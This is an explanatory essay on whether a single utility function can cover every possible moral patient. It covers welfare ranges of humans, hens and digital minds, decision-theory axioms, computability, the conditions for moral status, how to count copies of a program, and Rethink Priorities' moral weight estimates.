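# Whether one utility function can cover every possible moral patient

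## Utility functions, moral patients and what makes a class open

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a real number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists mostly use one to represent a single agent's preferences. Moral philosophers also use a single function to rank whole worlds by how well things go for all moral patients, the beings whose interests or welfare count morally for their own sake. Nobody has a full list of moral patients. Humans are included, many animals probably are, and undiscovered or artificial minds may be too.

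Moral patients therefore look like an open class, meaning a class with a condition for membership but whose members or kinds nobody could list in advance. The list might be endless, new kinds might keep appearing, or people might disagree about the condition itself. The claim that a single utility function can't cover such a class could mean that no such function exists, that one exists but no program could compute it, or that nobody knows what values it should assign.

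### Three options in one unit

Suppose a planner can fund only one of three projects. Option A benefits 100 humans, option B benefits 1,000 hens, and option C benefits 10,000 running copies of a program. Each project raises the welfare of each recipient by a tenth of the welfare range for its kind, and the benefits last equally long. Welfare here means how well things go for the being itself, and a welfare range is the distance between the worst and best states possible for a being of a given kind.

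The unit is one full human range, so option A is worth 100 × 0.1 = 10. If w is a hen's range as a fraction of a human's, and v is one copy's, then option B is worth 1,000 × 0.1 × w = 100w and option C is worth 10,000 × 0.1 × v = 1,000v. So A beats B if w is below 0.1, A beats C if v is below 0.01, and B beats C if w is more than ten times v.

This arithmetic assumes that benefits to different beings can be added together, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that converts animal welfare into human units in much the same way, calls the second assumption unitarianism. The rival view, hierarchicalism, allows the same amount of welfare to matter more in some individuals than in others. A hierarchicalist could use the same arithmetic, but w would have to include a discount for the hen's status as well as any difference in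 range.

Option B is about the size of a real reform, the move from conventional cages to cage-free systems. In an illustration from Rethink Priorities, hens in conventional cages are halfway from neutral to the worst welfare they could have, and hens in cage-free systems are a quarter of the way. If a hen's welfare range is symmetrical around the neutral point, the move covers an eighth of the whole range.

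Rethink Priorities' median estimate of w for chickens is 0.332, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. At the median, option B is worth 33.2, more than three times as much as option A. At the 5th percentile, it is worth 0.2, a fiftieth as much as A. The organisation describes its estimates as placeholders. They assume hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make up welfare, and they already include a discount for the chance that chickens have no experiences.

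There is even less evidence for v, since those estimates cover eleven farmed species and no programs. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda, leaves open how far methods for comparing animals would help with minds on inorganic hardware, and whether the range is the right property to compare. It also leaves open how to weigh the number of subjects against the number of experiences, which matters in practice for 10,000 copies of one program.

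### Who counts as a moral patient

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if and only if it counts morally, even a little, for its own sake. On one reading of Kant, people should avoid cruelty to animals because it may lead them to mistreat humans. That is a reason to be kind to hens for the sake of humans, so it doesn't give hens moral status. A planner who accepted only this reason would set w at zero and count any benefit of option B on the human side.

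People have asked whether fetuses, animals, trees, species, ecosystems and even mountains have moral status. The definition of "moral patient" above is narrower because it requires interests or welfare, and it is hard to see what a mountain's welfare range would be.

Philosophers also disagree about what follows from having moral status. On the utilitarian approach, a being with moral status has a claim to have its interests included in calculating which act does the most good. On the non-utilitarian approach, we have reasons to act for the being's sake that come before that calculation and may conflict with it. Most who hold the second view would forbid killing one person to save several. They could still accept a function that ranks outcomes, but whether one exists would matter less because the ranking wouldn't settle what anyone should do.

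The Global Priorities Institute lists at least three candidates for the membership condition: sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), consciousness of any sort, and desires or agency, with or without consciousness. Humans meet all three, but the conditions give different results for option C, so the planner can't say whether v is above zero until she has picked one.

### From a ranking to numbers

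A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes that match a ranking of them. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, it places one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, C is at least as good as A. For a finite set of outcomes, a matching utility function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive (*Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015).

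Such numbers, called ordinal utilities, record only order, which isn't enough once there is risk. Suppose the copies in option C are equally likely to have no experiences, which makes C worth 0, or to have v = 0.1, which makes C worth 100. Option A is worth 10. If we label these three outcomes 0, 1 and 2 from worst to best, C averages 1 and ties with A. If we label them 0, 1 and 50, C averages 25 and beats A. Both sets of labels record the same order, so ordinal utilities can't determine whether C is better than A.

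Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by ranking gambles as well as sure outcomes. Give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, then ask what chance of the best would make the gamble exactly as good as A. If the answer is one in ten, A gets 0.1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then asked when a whole ranking of gambles fits such numbers, and found four conditions:

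- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: the requirement above, now applied to gambles.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and some third thing is at least as good as a gamble, at the same odds, between A and that third thing.
- The Archimedean condition, also called continuity: for a bad, a middling and a good option, some odds make a gamble between the bad and the good no better than the middling one, and other odds make it no worse. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, glosses this as ruling out gambles infinitely better or worse than others.

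They proved that a ranking of a finite set of outcomes and the gambles over them meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem does not determine which ranking is right, since a planner who cares only about humans and a planner who cares only about hens can both meet its conditions.

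Each condition has critics. The economist Maurice Allais presented a famous case against independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Both options pay $2,400 on those 66 tickets. When that payment is removed from both, the choice is between a 34 in 100 chance of $2,400 and a 33 in 100 chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. The switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way.

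The Archimedean condition seems wrong to people who say they would accept no chance of death for $10, although they would presumably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. Transitivity has a stronger defence. Someone who prefers C to B, B to A and A to C will pay a little for at least one of the swaps around this circle, and will end up with the option she started with but less money.

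Completeness is the most doubtful condition in the planner's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is doubtful that a person must have a view either way. Comparing a tenth of a human's range with a tenth of a hen's seems, if anything, harder.

### One agent's preferences and the value of a world

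Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote about the preferences of a single agent. The zero and unit of each agent's utility function are arbitrary, so the planner can't simply collect a function from each human, hen and copy and add them up. Two people who rank the same holidays in the same order and accept the same gambles between them would have identical utility functions, even if one would be delighted with the top choice and the other would merely dislike it least. Likewise, multiplying every number in a hen's function by a thousand leaves it an equally good record of what the hen prefers. The planner therefore can't derive w from the hen's preferences alone, and needs a further assumption about how welfare compares across beings.

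A function that ranks whole worlds instead represents a relation of "better than" between worlds, and the theorem applies to that relation if it meets the four conditions. The philosopher John Broome argues that transitivity, at least, is part of the meaning of "better". The theorem doesn't require a world's number to be a plain sum of welfare, as it is in the planner's arithmetic. A function that gives extra weight to the worst-off can also meet the four conditions.

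### What a program can work out

A function is computable if some program can evaluate it, to any desired precision, in a finite number of steps. In the 1930s, Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other mathematicians precisely defined computability in several ways that proved equivalent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004). These definitions require time and memory to be finite but set no other limit on them. For a utility function to be computable, Lopez-Wild requires an algorithm that takes a coded description of a gamble or event and returns a code for its utility.

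Any function on a finite list is computable, because a program can contain a table with one row per input. Three rows cover A, B and C. Each entry must be a number whose digits a program can produce, but any that isn't can be rounded. The course notes *Computability* include a proof by table look-up that every finite set is decidable, and the admission that many people find the result "uninspiring, even wrong somehow". The discomfort is understandable, since a correct table can exist without anyone knowing what to write in it. A planner who can't tell whether w is 0.002 or 0.869 has two candidate tables, both trivial to compute, and a faster computer won't help the planner choose between them.

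So only an infinite domain can raise a problem of computability. Option C could supply one, because programs can be of any length and a rule that gives v for every program can't be a finite table. But a function with an infinite domain can still be computable. Addition has infinitely many inputs, and two instructions cover them all: 0 + y is y, and (n + 1) + y is one more than n + y. Some problems that seem to require an infinite search need only a finite one. To find out whether a network of n points contains a loop, it is enough to check loops of length up to n, because any longer loop must pass through some point twice and so contains a shorter one.

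A counting argument shows that almost all sets of natural numbers are undecidable, meaning that no program can decide what is in them. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many sets of natural numbers to number in this way. This does not show that the set of moral patients is probably undecidable, because the sets that people manage to describe are nothing like a random sample. The same argument shows that almost all functions on the natural numbers are uncomputable, yet addition is computable. A sceptic needs a specific reason to think that the set of moral patients is undecidable, of the kind that Turing found for the question of whether a given program ever stops.

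A problem that is computable in principle can still take too long to solve in practice. If a task takes 17n steps, a modern computer can handle an input of size n = 1 billion in under a minute. If it takes 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, some inputs of size 100 would take longer than a human lifetime. The planner could face this problem with only 100 beings to choose among. If the value of helping each being depended on exactly which others were helped, choosing by checking every group would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ groups, or about 10³⁰.

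### Five ways to fail

The project of writing one function over all moral patients can fail in five ways, and each needs its own evidence.

1. No function exists. The ranking has a gap or a cycle, or makes some outcome infinitely better than another, so no assignment of real numbers fits it.
2. A function exists, but nobody can define it explicitly. A proof can show that some function fits a ranking without giving a formula for one. As Lopez-Wild points out, the classical theorem does not in general provide a way to find the function when there are infinitely many outcomes. In the worst case there is no formula to find.
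3. The function is definable but uncomputable. Let v be 1 for programs that eventually stop and 0 for the rest. As ethics this is silly, but it is a perfectly explicit definition, and no program gives the right v in every case.
4. The function is computable but too slow to use, like the search through 2¹⁰⁰ groups.
5. The function is underspecified, meaning that accepted principles and evidence leave some of its values open. The published range for w puts option B anywhere from far below option A to far above it.

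With only A, B and C to rank, a table of three rows avoids any problem with definition, computability or speed. The planner can then fail only because the ranking has a gap or a cycle, or because w and v haven't been settled. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in accepting gaps in a person's preferences as long as she could fill them without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. Each way of filling them gives a different utility function, so a gap leaves the planner with a family of functions. Not knowing w does the same, which makes the two problems easy to confuse. Better evidence about hens might narrow the range of w, but if a human's gain and a hen's gain are truly incomparable, no evidence about hens will close the gap.

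## Deciding which beings count and how to count them

The planner must decide which beings her function covers before she can assign it any values. In her arithmetic for options A, B and C, she counted 100 humans, 1,000 hens and 10,000 copies of a program as 11,100 separate moral patients. To defend that figure, she needs a condition for being a moral patient, evidence about which systems meet it, and a rule for deciding whether she is counting one patient or several.

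The class of moral patients could be open in four senses. The condition for membership might be vague or disputed. The condition might be clear, but nobody knows which systems meet it. The class might have infinitely many members. Or it might always grow, so that no set contains all of it. These senses affect a utility function very differently, and some hardly affect it at all.

### What a being needs in order to count

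The most common condition is sentience. *Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) describes sentientism as the view that all and only sentient systems deserve moral concern. Peter Singer's influential argument for it, as *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (Mogensen, 2024) summarises it, is that a being counts for its own sake if and only if its life can go better or worse for it, which is possible if and only if it is sentient. This explains why rocks don't count. It also makes v zero if the program in option C never feels good or bad, whatever else it can do.

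Other philosophers think that consciousness is enough for a being to count morally, even without good or bad feelings. The Global Priorities Institute cites David Chalmers for this view. The view differs from sentientism only over conscious beings without such feelings, such as one that sees colours and follows arguments but has never enjoyed or minded anything. If destroying such a being for convenience would wrong it, sentience isn't necessary. A sentientist can question whether the being would lose anything, since nothing in its future would have been pleasant. Neither side has much to support its answer beyond an intuition about the case.

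In *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Shelly Kagan distinguishes standing (whether a being counts at all) from status (how much it counts), as Sebo (2019) explains in a review of the book. Kagan takes either sentience or agency to be sufficient for standing, so a being that sets and pursues goals counts even if it feels nothing. Delon's *Agential value* also treats agency as an independent source of moral status, and Delon knew of nobody but Kagan who had considered the view in any detail.

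*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies a similar idea to existing software. Its main example is the language agent, a language model inside a larger program that stores its observations, goals and plans as written text. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into its plans. On one leading theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that standard, the agent wanted a party. If getting what one wants is good for one, the agent's life can go better or worse, and the argument so far does not assume that the agent has experiences.

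Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the obvious objection that only conscious beings can have welfare, which they call the Consciousness Requirement. They also think it is an open question whether language agents are conscious. Most philosophers of welfare accept that a sentient being's life can improve without any change in how it feels, for instance when a desire is satisfied without the being's knowledge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask why the life of a non-sentient being couldn't improve in the same way. To conclude that such a being is a moral patient, they rely on what they call Simple Connection, the principle that anything that can possess a welfare good has welfare.

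Someone could reject Simple Connection and hold that a satisfied desire is good only for a conscious being. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object by imagining a creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then giving it a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. If satisfying its desires didn't benefit it before, adding the white field shouldn't change that. They also point out that a person's desires can be satisfied during dreamless sleep, and that she might say on waking that her life had improved. A defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that welfare requires only the capacity for consciousness. But a being could have this capacity and never use it, so some welfare subjects might live their whole lives without a single experience.

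The white field example is a good argument against the entry-ticket view, but a weaker one against the view that fulfilling a particular desire benefits you only if you would feel something about getting what you want. Mogensen develops a view close to this second one. He distinguishes behavioural desire, which is the motivation to bring something about, from attitudinal desire, which involves finding the prospect appealing. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because you don't want to be the person who takes it. You did what you were most motivated to do, but you seem to have given something up. If so, only attitudinal desires matter for welfare. Mogensen thinks that these desires involve emotions or similar states, and that there are good grounds for thinking such states can occur without consciousness. On this view, an unconscious being could count if it had such states, but a program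 wouldn't count merely because it pursues goals.

Mogensen also wants to avoid counting corporations as moral patients. Corporations have aims and act on them, and some philosophers think these aims belong to the corporation itself and can't be reduced to those of its members. On the behavioural account, the planner might need a term for Samsung as well as terms for its employees. "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," Mogensen writes. That doesn't prove that corporations don't count, but anyone who counts unconscious goal-seekers should either explain why Samsung is different or count it too.

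The dispute is far from settled. Veit defends the Consciousness Requirement in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* and thinks Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case against it fails. Mogensen reports in *Once More Without Feeling* that many philosophers still think consciousness is necessary for moral standing, but that dissenters seem to be growing in number.

Sebo notes that some people take moral status to depend partly on things outside the being, such as its context and relationships. Humans, for example, have reciprocal relationships with one another and know more about how to help one another. Sebo warns that people who confuse relational status with intrinsic status may credit humans with a higher intrinsic status for reasons that are really about relationships. If a program matters because it has been a family's companion for years, a utility function that ranks whole worlds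 can include this, because the relationship is part of the world. But if the program matters more *to the family* than to a stranger, the family and the stranger should rank the same worlds differently, and no single function can represent both rankings.

Suppose the copies in option C are language agents that pursue goals but feel nothing, not even unconsciously. Under sentientism, v is zero and option C is worthless. On Kagan's view, the copies count, and C is better than A if v is above 0.01. The two sides could agree on every fact about the program, so research on it wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Each condition gives the planner a workable function, but she lacks a reason to choose between them.

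### A clear condition and unknown members

If the planner settles on sentience, she still has to find out who is sentient. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and if the evidence is rich enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions against them.

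His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, lobsters, all adult insects and human fetuses from the second trimester. An AI system would qualify if it had the computational markers that certain theories associate with sentience. Spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematode worms are only "investigation priorities" because scientists haven't studied them enough, though some may be just as sentient as the candidates. So the hens in option B are candidates, and the copies in option C might be, depending on how the program works.

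The evidence is thin in borderline cases. Hermit crabs will put up with a stronger electric shock to keep a better shell, which Birch takes as a sign that they weigh what they stand to lose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, presumably without feeling anything. Birch includes adult insects partly because they have a brain structure called the central complex, and leaves out larvae because theirs is not fully developed. More popular theories hold that consciousness depends on how parts of the brain connect, not on having one particular region. Birch calls this a judgement call on which expert panels could differ.

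None of this prevents a utility function from existing. If there is a fact about whether insects feel anything, the function's value for insects depends on that fact, whether or not anyone knows it. The planner can estimate the probability that insects feel something and work with expected values, but a lot can depend on that probability. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10¹⁹ and suppose that many of them have at least a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences. If all of them had exactly that much, their combined capacity would equal that of 10¹³ humans, over a thousand times the number now alive. Even if the planner thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that insects feel anything, her expected total for insects would be larger than the total for humanity.

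Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think arguments in Birch's book and in Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) point towards conclusions about as radical as this, although Birch and Sebo both stop at more modest proposals for the near term. The reviewers don't say whether readers should accept the conclusion or give up one of the premises. People who give up the moral premise change the condition for counting because of what they learned about which beings meet it. Similarly, if everything turned out to be conscious, anyone sure that some things don't matter would have to deny that consciousness is sufficient for mattering. So the planner can't always settle the condition before finding out which beings meet it.

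### Cases with no fact to find

Probabilities of sentience make sense if each system is either sentient or not. But a fetus develops gradually, and it would be surprising if it became sentient at one exact instant. The alternative is a period in which there is no fact about whether it is sentient, just as there is no fact about exactly when a balding man becomes bald.

Scientific theories of consciousness seem to lead to borderline cases. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe higher-order theories, a being is conscious if it has enough mental states that represent its other mental states. In global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if the brain or program broadcasts it to a range of cognitive systems. Any exact minimum number of states or systems would look arbitrary. If either kind of theory is right and there is no exact minimum, some possible minds are borderline.

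The main argument against borderline cases of consciousness is that nobody seems able to describe one. With a half-bald man, we can count his hairs and see that only the word "bald" is vague. But a faint or confused feeling is still a feeling, and it is hard to see what could lie between that and no feeling at all. A defender of borderline cases can reply that this is the wrong test, because imagining such a state from the inside means imagining having an experience, so the attempt would fail even if borderline states were common.

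A borderline patient is different from an uncertain one. In the earlier gamble, option C is worth 100 if the copies are sentient and 0 if they aren't. If the planner gives each possibility an even chance, C has an expected value of 50, and research might later change that figure. If the copies are borderline, she has nothing to be unsure about. She could treat sentience as a matter of degree and give the copies half the value, which also comes to 50, but no research would change this figure because it would describe the copies themselves. Or she could accept both 100 and 0, which would leave her with two utility functions, only one of which ranks C above A.

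### Numbering every possible mind

The beings discussed so far are ones that somebody has thought of. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, tries to describe all possible minds. He argues that if materialism is true, software can accurately simulate human and animal minds, so all minds are programs. Programs can be numbered, as in the earlier counting argument, so each mind would have its own number, and one could in principle list all minds from the smallest number up.

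The list of possible minds never ends if a difference in one fact they know is enough to make two minds different. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied with its favourite number changed to N + 1, and repeating this step gives infinitely many minds. Printing the list would also require telling which numbers encode minds, and no general procedure does that for every program. But the numbering doesn't depend on our ability to identify the minds, just as every prime has a place among the whole numbers whether or not anyone has found it.

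A utility function can cover an endless list of this kind with a single rule, since a mind whose favourite number is 7 presumably has the same welfare range as one whose favourite number is 8. The planner would have more trouble if there were infinitely many kinds of mind that each needed a separate judgement. Whether there are depends on what the space of possible minds is like. Ivan Havel pictured a space with a separate axis for every conceivable ability. On Eliezer Yudkowsky's map, humans fill a tiny circle inside the slightly larger circle of biological life, and minds in general fill the rest. Aaron Sloman, in a 1984 paper cited by Yampolskiy, thought that the space contains many discontinuities and is neither a smooth continuum nor a simple division into things with minds and things without. If Sloman is right, the planner can't assume that what holds for humans and hens changes only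 gradually as minds become less like theirs.

The numbering also rests on two disputed assumptions. One is that the program determines everything that matters. The Global Priorities Institute lists as an open question whether consciousness needs a particular biological material, or even the right evolutionary history. If it does, a brain and a perfect simulation of it could have the same number even though only the brain is a moral patient.

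The other assumption is that a finite string can describe a mind completely. *Is there a physical continuum?* (2021) offers a simple model of a brain made of parts, each in one of several possible states. If there are finitely many parts, and the states of each part can be put in a numbered list, then so can the states of the whole brain. If there are infinitely many parts, or even one part whose state can vary continuously, the brain has too many possible states to list, for much the same reason that there are too many sets of natural numbers to list. A utility function could still exist, since a function can assign a number to every point on a line. But no program could take an exact description of every possible state of such a brain as its input, because programs read finite strings.

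### When there is always one more

The last sense of "open" comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Michael Dummett called a concept indefinitely extensible if, whenever we form a definite conception of a totality of things that fall under it, we can use that totality to describe a larger one. Wright sets this beside an earlier passage from Bertrand Russell, in which any collection we hope is complete immediately generates a new member. The standard example is the ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past infinity. For any set of ordinals there is an ordinal larger than all of them, so no set contains every ordinal. It is hard to say what "definite" means in Dummett's definition except "not indefinitely extensible".

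The best-known arguments about whether moral patients could be like this concern angels, because angels don't take up room. In *A Purely Recombinatorial Puzzle*, Fritz starts from two natural thoughts. The first is that whatever angels there are, there could have been all of those and one more. The second is that all possible angels could exist together, since they don't get in each other's way. These can't both be true, because if all possible angels existed, there couldn't be one more. Fritz notes that the same puzzle arises for certain particles if unlimited numbers of them could share a place. It would arise equally for minds that could do so.

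John Hawthorne and Gabriel Uzquiano asked in 2011 how many angels could share a single point. Cotnoir, in *How Many Angels Can be in the Same Place*, sets out two possible answers in terms of the alephs, the endless series of sizes that infinite sets can have. Under Indefinite Extensibility, for each aleph there could be at least that many angels, but never so many that they exceed every aleph. Under Plenitude, there could be at least as many angels as there are alephs, which is too many to form a set. Hawthorne and Uzquiano object that Plenitude conflicts with the principle that any things whatever make up a further whole. Cotnoir replies that angels in the same place are parts of one another, which removes the conflict.

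In standard mathematics the domain of a function is a set, so no ordinary function has every possible patient in its domain on either of two views about how many minds there could be. On the first view, the patients in any one outcome form a set, but all possible patients together don't. On the second, even a single outcome might contain too many patients to form a set.

A rule for welfare could apply to every patient even if no set contains them all, just as the rule "add one" applies to every ordinal although no set contains all ordinals. These collections often grow only through duplication. Fritz reports that Daniel Nolan started from the premise that, for any size of infinity, there could be that many duplicates of a given object, and concluded that there is no set of all possible objects. Duplicates presumably have the same welfare range. So if Yampolskiy is right about programs, the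 planner can give a value to each numbered kind of mind and let each outcome record how many of each kind it contains. Adding up infinitely many welfares is a separate difficulty, which none of her three options addresses.

The word "possible" also causes a problem. Fritz suspects that his puzzle arises because words for possibility shift their meaning with context. Roberts (2019), in *Modal Expansionism*, proposes that for any objective kind of possibility there is a broader one. If either is right, "every possible moral patient" doesn't refer to a definite class until someone specifies the kind of possibility. "Every patient that could exist under the actual laws of physics" is definite enough for a planner to work with.

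### How many patients are 10,000 copies?

Even with a clear condition for which beings count and full knowledge of the program, the planner still has to decide how many patients the copies are. She valued option C at 1,000v by counting them as 10,000 patients. If all the copies together are one patient, option C is worth only 1 × 0.1 × v = 0.1v. To beat option A, v would then have to be above 100, which means the program would need a welfare range more than a hundred times a human's, instead of more than a hundredth of a human's as before.

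One proposal is to count minds by what they contain. Yampolskiy holds that a mind can't really be cloned, because copies gather different experiences as soon as they run, as identical twins do. On this view, the planner's 10,000 copies would count as 10,000 patients. But copies of a fixed program stay identical if they receive exactly the same inputs and nothing in them is random. Suppose the copies in option C run like this for an hour, and then each reads its own serial number. Counting by contents gives one patient during the first hour and 10,000 afterwards. It seems implausible that reading a serial number makes the same relief 10,000 times more valuable.

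She could instead count running processes, which gives 10,000 from the start, but then she has to decide what one process is. Some machines perform every step twice and compare the results to catch errors, which could count as one run of the program or two. If a machine repeats only three steps in ten, the answer might be 1.3. Nick Bostrom has suggested, based on some thought experiments, that there could be a fractional number of minds, such as 0.3 of one. The function would still work with a fractional count. If the copies amount to n patients, option C is worth 0.1 × n × v, where n can be any positive number. With v at 0.1, C is worth more than A once n is above 1,000.

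Counting processes also requires a theory of when a physical object runs a program. If the theory is loose enough, almost any object runs almost any program, and the 10,000 official copies would be a tiny part of the total. Philosophers have proposed stricter theories to avoid this problem, but the Global Priorities Institute says a theory strict enough to avoid it might imply that a detailed simulation of a human brain isn't conscious, which would lower v as well as the count.

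Copies may also share parts. If two copies use the same module and it produces a pain, there might be one pain with two sufferers, or two pains. The Institute asks how much the number of subjects should matter in such a case, and whether that depends on how much they overlap. It also asks which interests depend on personal identity when digital minds can merge. If the 10,000 copies merged into one the day after the planner helped them, she would have to decide whether she had helped one patient or 10,000. Better evidence about what the program feels wouldn't answer this, so two planners could agree exactly on v and still disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the value of option C.

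## Comparing welfare between different kinds of minds

Suppose the planner counts every hen and every copy as one patient. She still needs w and v, the welfare ranges of a hen and a copy as fractions of a human's. Option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 100w, so B beats A exactly when w is above 0.1. To find out whether it is, she has to put humans and hens on one scale, and it isn't obvious what would make one scale right and another wrong.

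### Why preferences don't fix the scale

Multiplying a hen's utility function by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it does change any sum that includes it. Suppose the hen's function u assigns 0 to having no dust bath and 1 to having one. If providing the bath lowers a human's utility by 1.5, it lowers the sum of their utilities by 0.5 when the hen's function is u, but raises the sum by 0.5 when it is 2u.

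Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, conclude that comparing preferences between beings requires additional structure to put their utility functions on a common scale. They cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1953 that under certain assumptions the best way to combine people's utility functions is a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the planner can't get w or v from it.

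### Giving every being the same scale

The simplest extra structure sets every being's worst state at 0 and its best at 1. Then w and v both equal 1, so option A is worth 10, option B 100 and option C 1,000.

Another method is to equalise variance, a measure of how far a being's utilities spread around their average. In the planner's case, this gives the same ranking. Each being gains from one of the three options and gets nothing from the other two, so equalising the variances makes every gain the same size, and the option that benefits the most beings ranks first.

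Equalising ranges and equalising variances give different results when some beings are harder to please than others. Suppose that, out of 100 equally weighted outcomes, a fussy being wants exactly one and an easy-going being is content with any of 50. If both have a utility of 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, their ranges are the same. But the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.1 for the fussy being's utilities and 0.5 for the easy-going being's. Equalising variances therefore makes satisfying the fussy being count about five times as much as satisfying the easy-going one.

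Shulman and Bostrom object that methods like these, which aim to give every agent an equal say, ignore psychological complexity, so a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a person. The methods also leave out the emotional side of desire, which people use to judge how strongly they and others want something. And they give powerful agents no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful might have no reason to cooperate. Weights that reflect bargaining power would avoid that problem, but they come close to "might makes right" and would give no weight to hens, which have nothing to bargain with.

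Rescaling utilities to a range or variance of one also fails for some unfamiliar minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind with a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If that is all it wants, its utility is the same in every outcome a planner could bring about. Its range and variance over those outcomes are then both zero, and multiplying its utility by a constant leaves them at zero.

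An equal scale may be a fair way to share power, much as an election gives one vote each to people who care a lot and people who barely care. But the planner wants to know how much good each option does, and an equal scale assumes an answer to that question.

### Estimating ranges from behaviour and brains

The other approach is to look for evidence of how much different beings can feel. The most detailed attempt is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project. According to Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, the project ran from May 2021 to February 2023 and then became an Oxford University Press book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*.

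The project assumes hedonism, so a welfare range depends only on how intense a being's best and worst feelings can be. Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Feelings might motivate an animal by marking things as good or bad, give it a common scale for comparing its options, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals with richer emotions and more complex thinking might have more intense feelings.

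The team then searched the literature on 11 farmed species for over 100 traits that might serve as proxies. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop making a response that used to bring a reward. The researchers mostly scored traits as present or absent, combined the scores in several models and ran random simulations to get a spread of estimates for each species.

Rethink Priorities discounted its estimates for the chance that a species isn't sentient, and also adjusted them for how fast experience runs, using the fastest flicker of light an animal can see. It put the chance that species differ in speed of experience in a morally relevant way at about 70%, and the chance that flicker rates roughly track this speed at about 40%. Some animals see faster flicker than humans do, which helps explain why some of the upper estimates are above 1.

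| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
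| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The top of the human unit in these figures is the average welfare of an average human in full health, which is presumably below the most intense pleasure a human can feel. So the unit isn't quite the distance between the best and worst states a human could be in. If the planner measured option A against a human range twice as wide, she would have to halve w to 0.166.

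The size of a range also doesn't determine where its neutral point lies. A hen's range of 10 units could run from −5 to 5 or from −9 to 1, so removing a quarter of the worst possible suffering would be worth 1.25 units in the first case and 2.25 in the second. The planner avoids this problem only because her options are already stated as tenths of a whole range.

To compare whole lives, she would also need lifespans. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* defines a being's capacity for welfare as its range multiplied by its lifespan. An animal with half a human's range that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who lives for 80.

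### Disputes about the estimates

*Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights project* and Rethink Priorities' own 2023 account differ about which models produced the project's estimates. *Two critiques* reports that the behavioural and cognitive proxies have 60% of the weight, a model using neuron counts and other features of the nervous system has 30%, and a model giving all species equal welfare ranges has 10%. Rethink Priorities' account lists the equal-range model among those left out, and says critics could object that it biases the results in favour of animals.

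According to the critique, the proxies overlap. A pig scores separately for behaviour resembling anxiety, fear, depression and panic, although an animal that shows one of these will probably show the others. The researchers had built a model that grouped related proxies, but they didn't use it for the final figures. In a reply, the project's side accepts that double counting is a problem, and adds that if traits relevant to intensity do cluster, this is some evidence that welfare ranges don't differ much.

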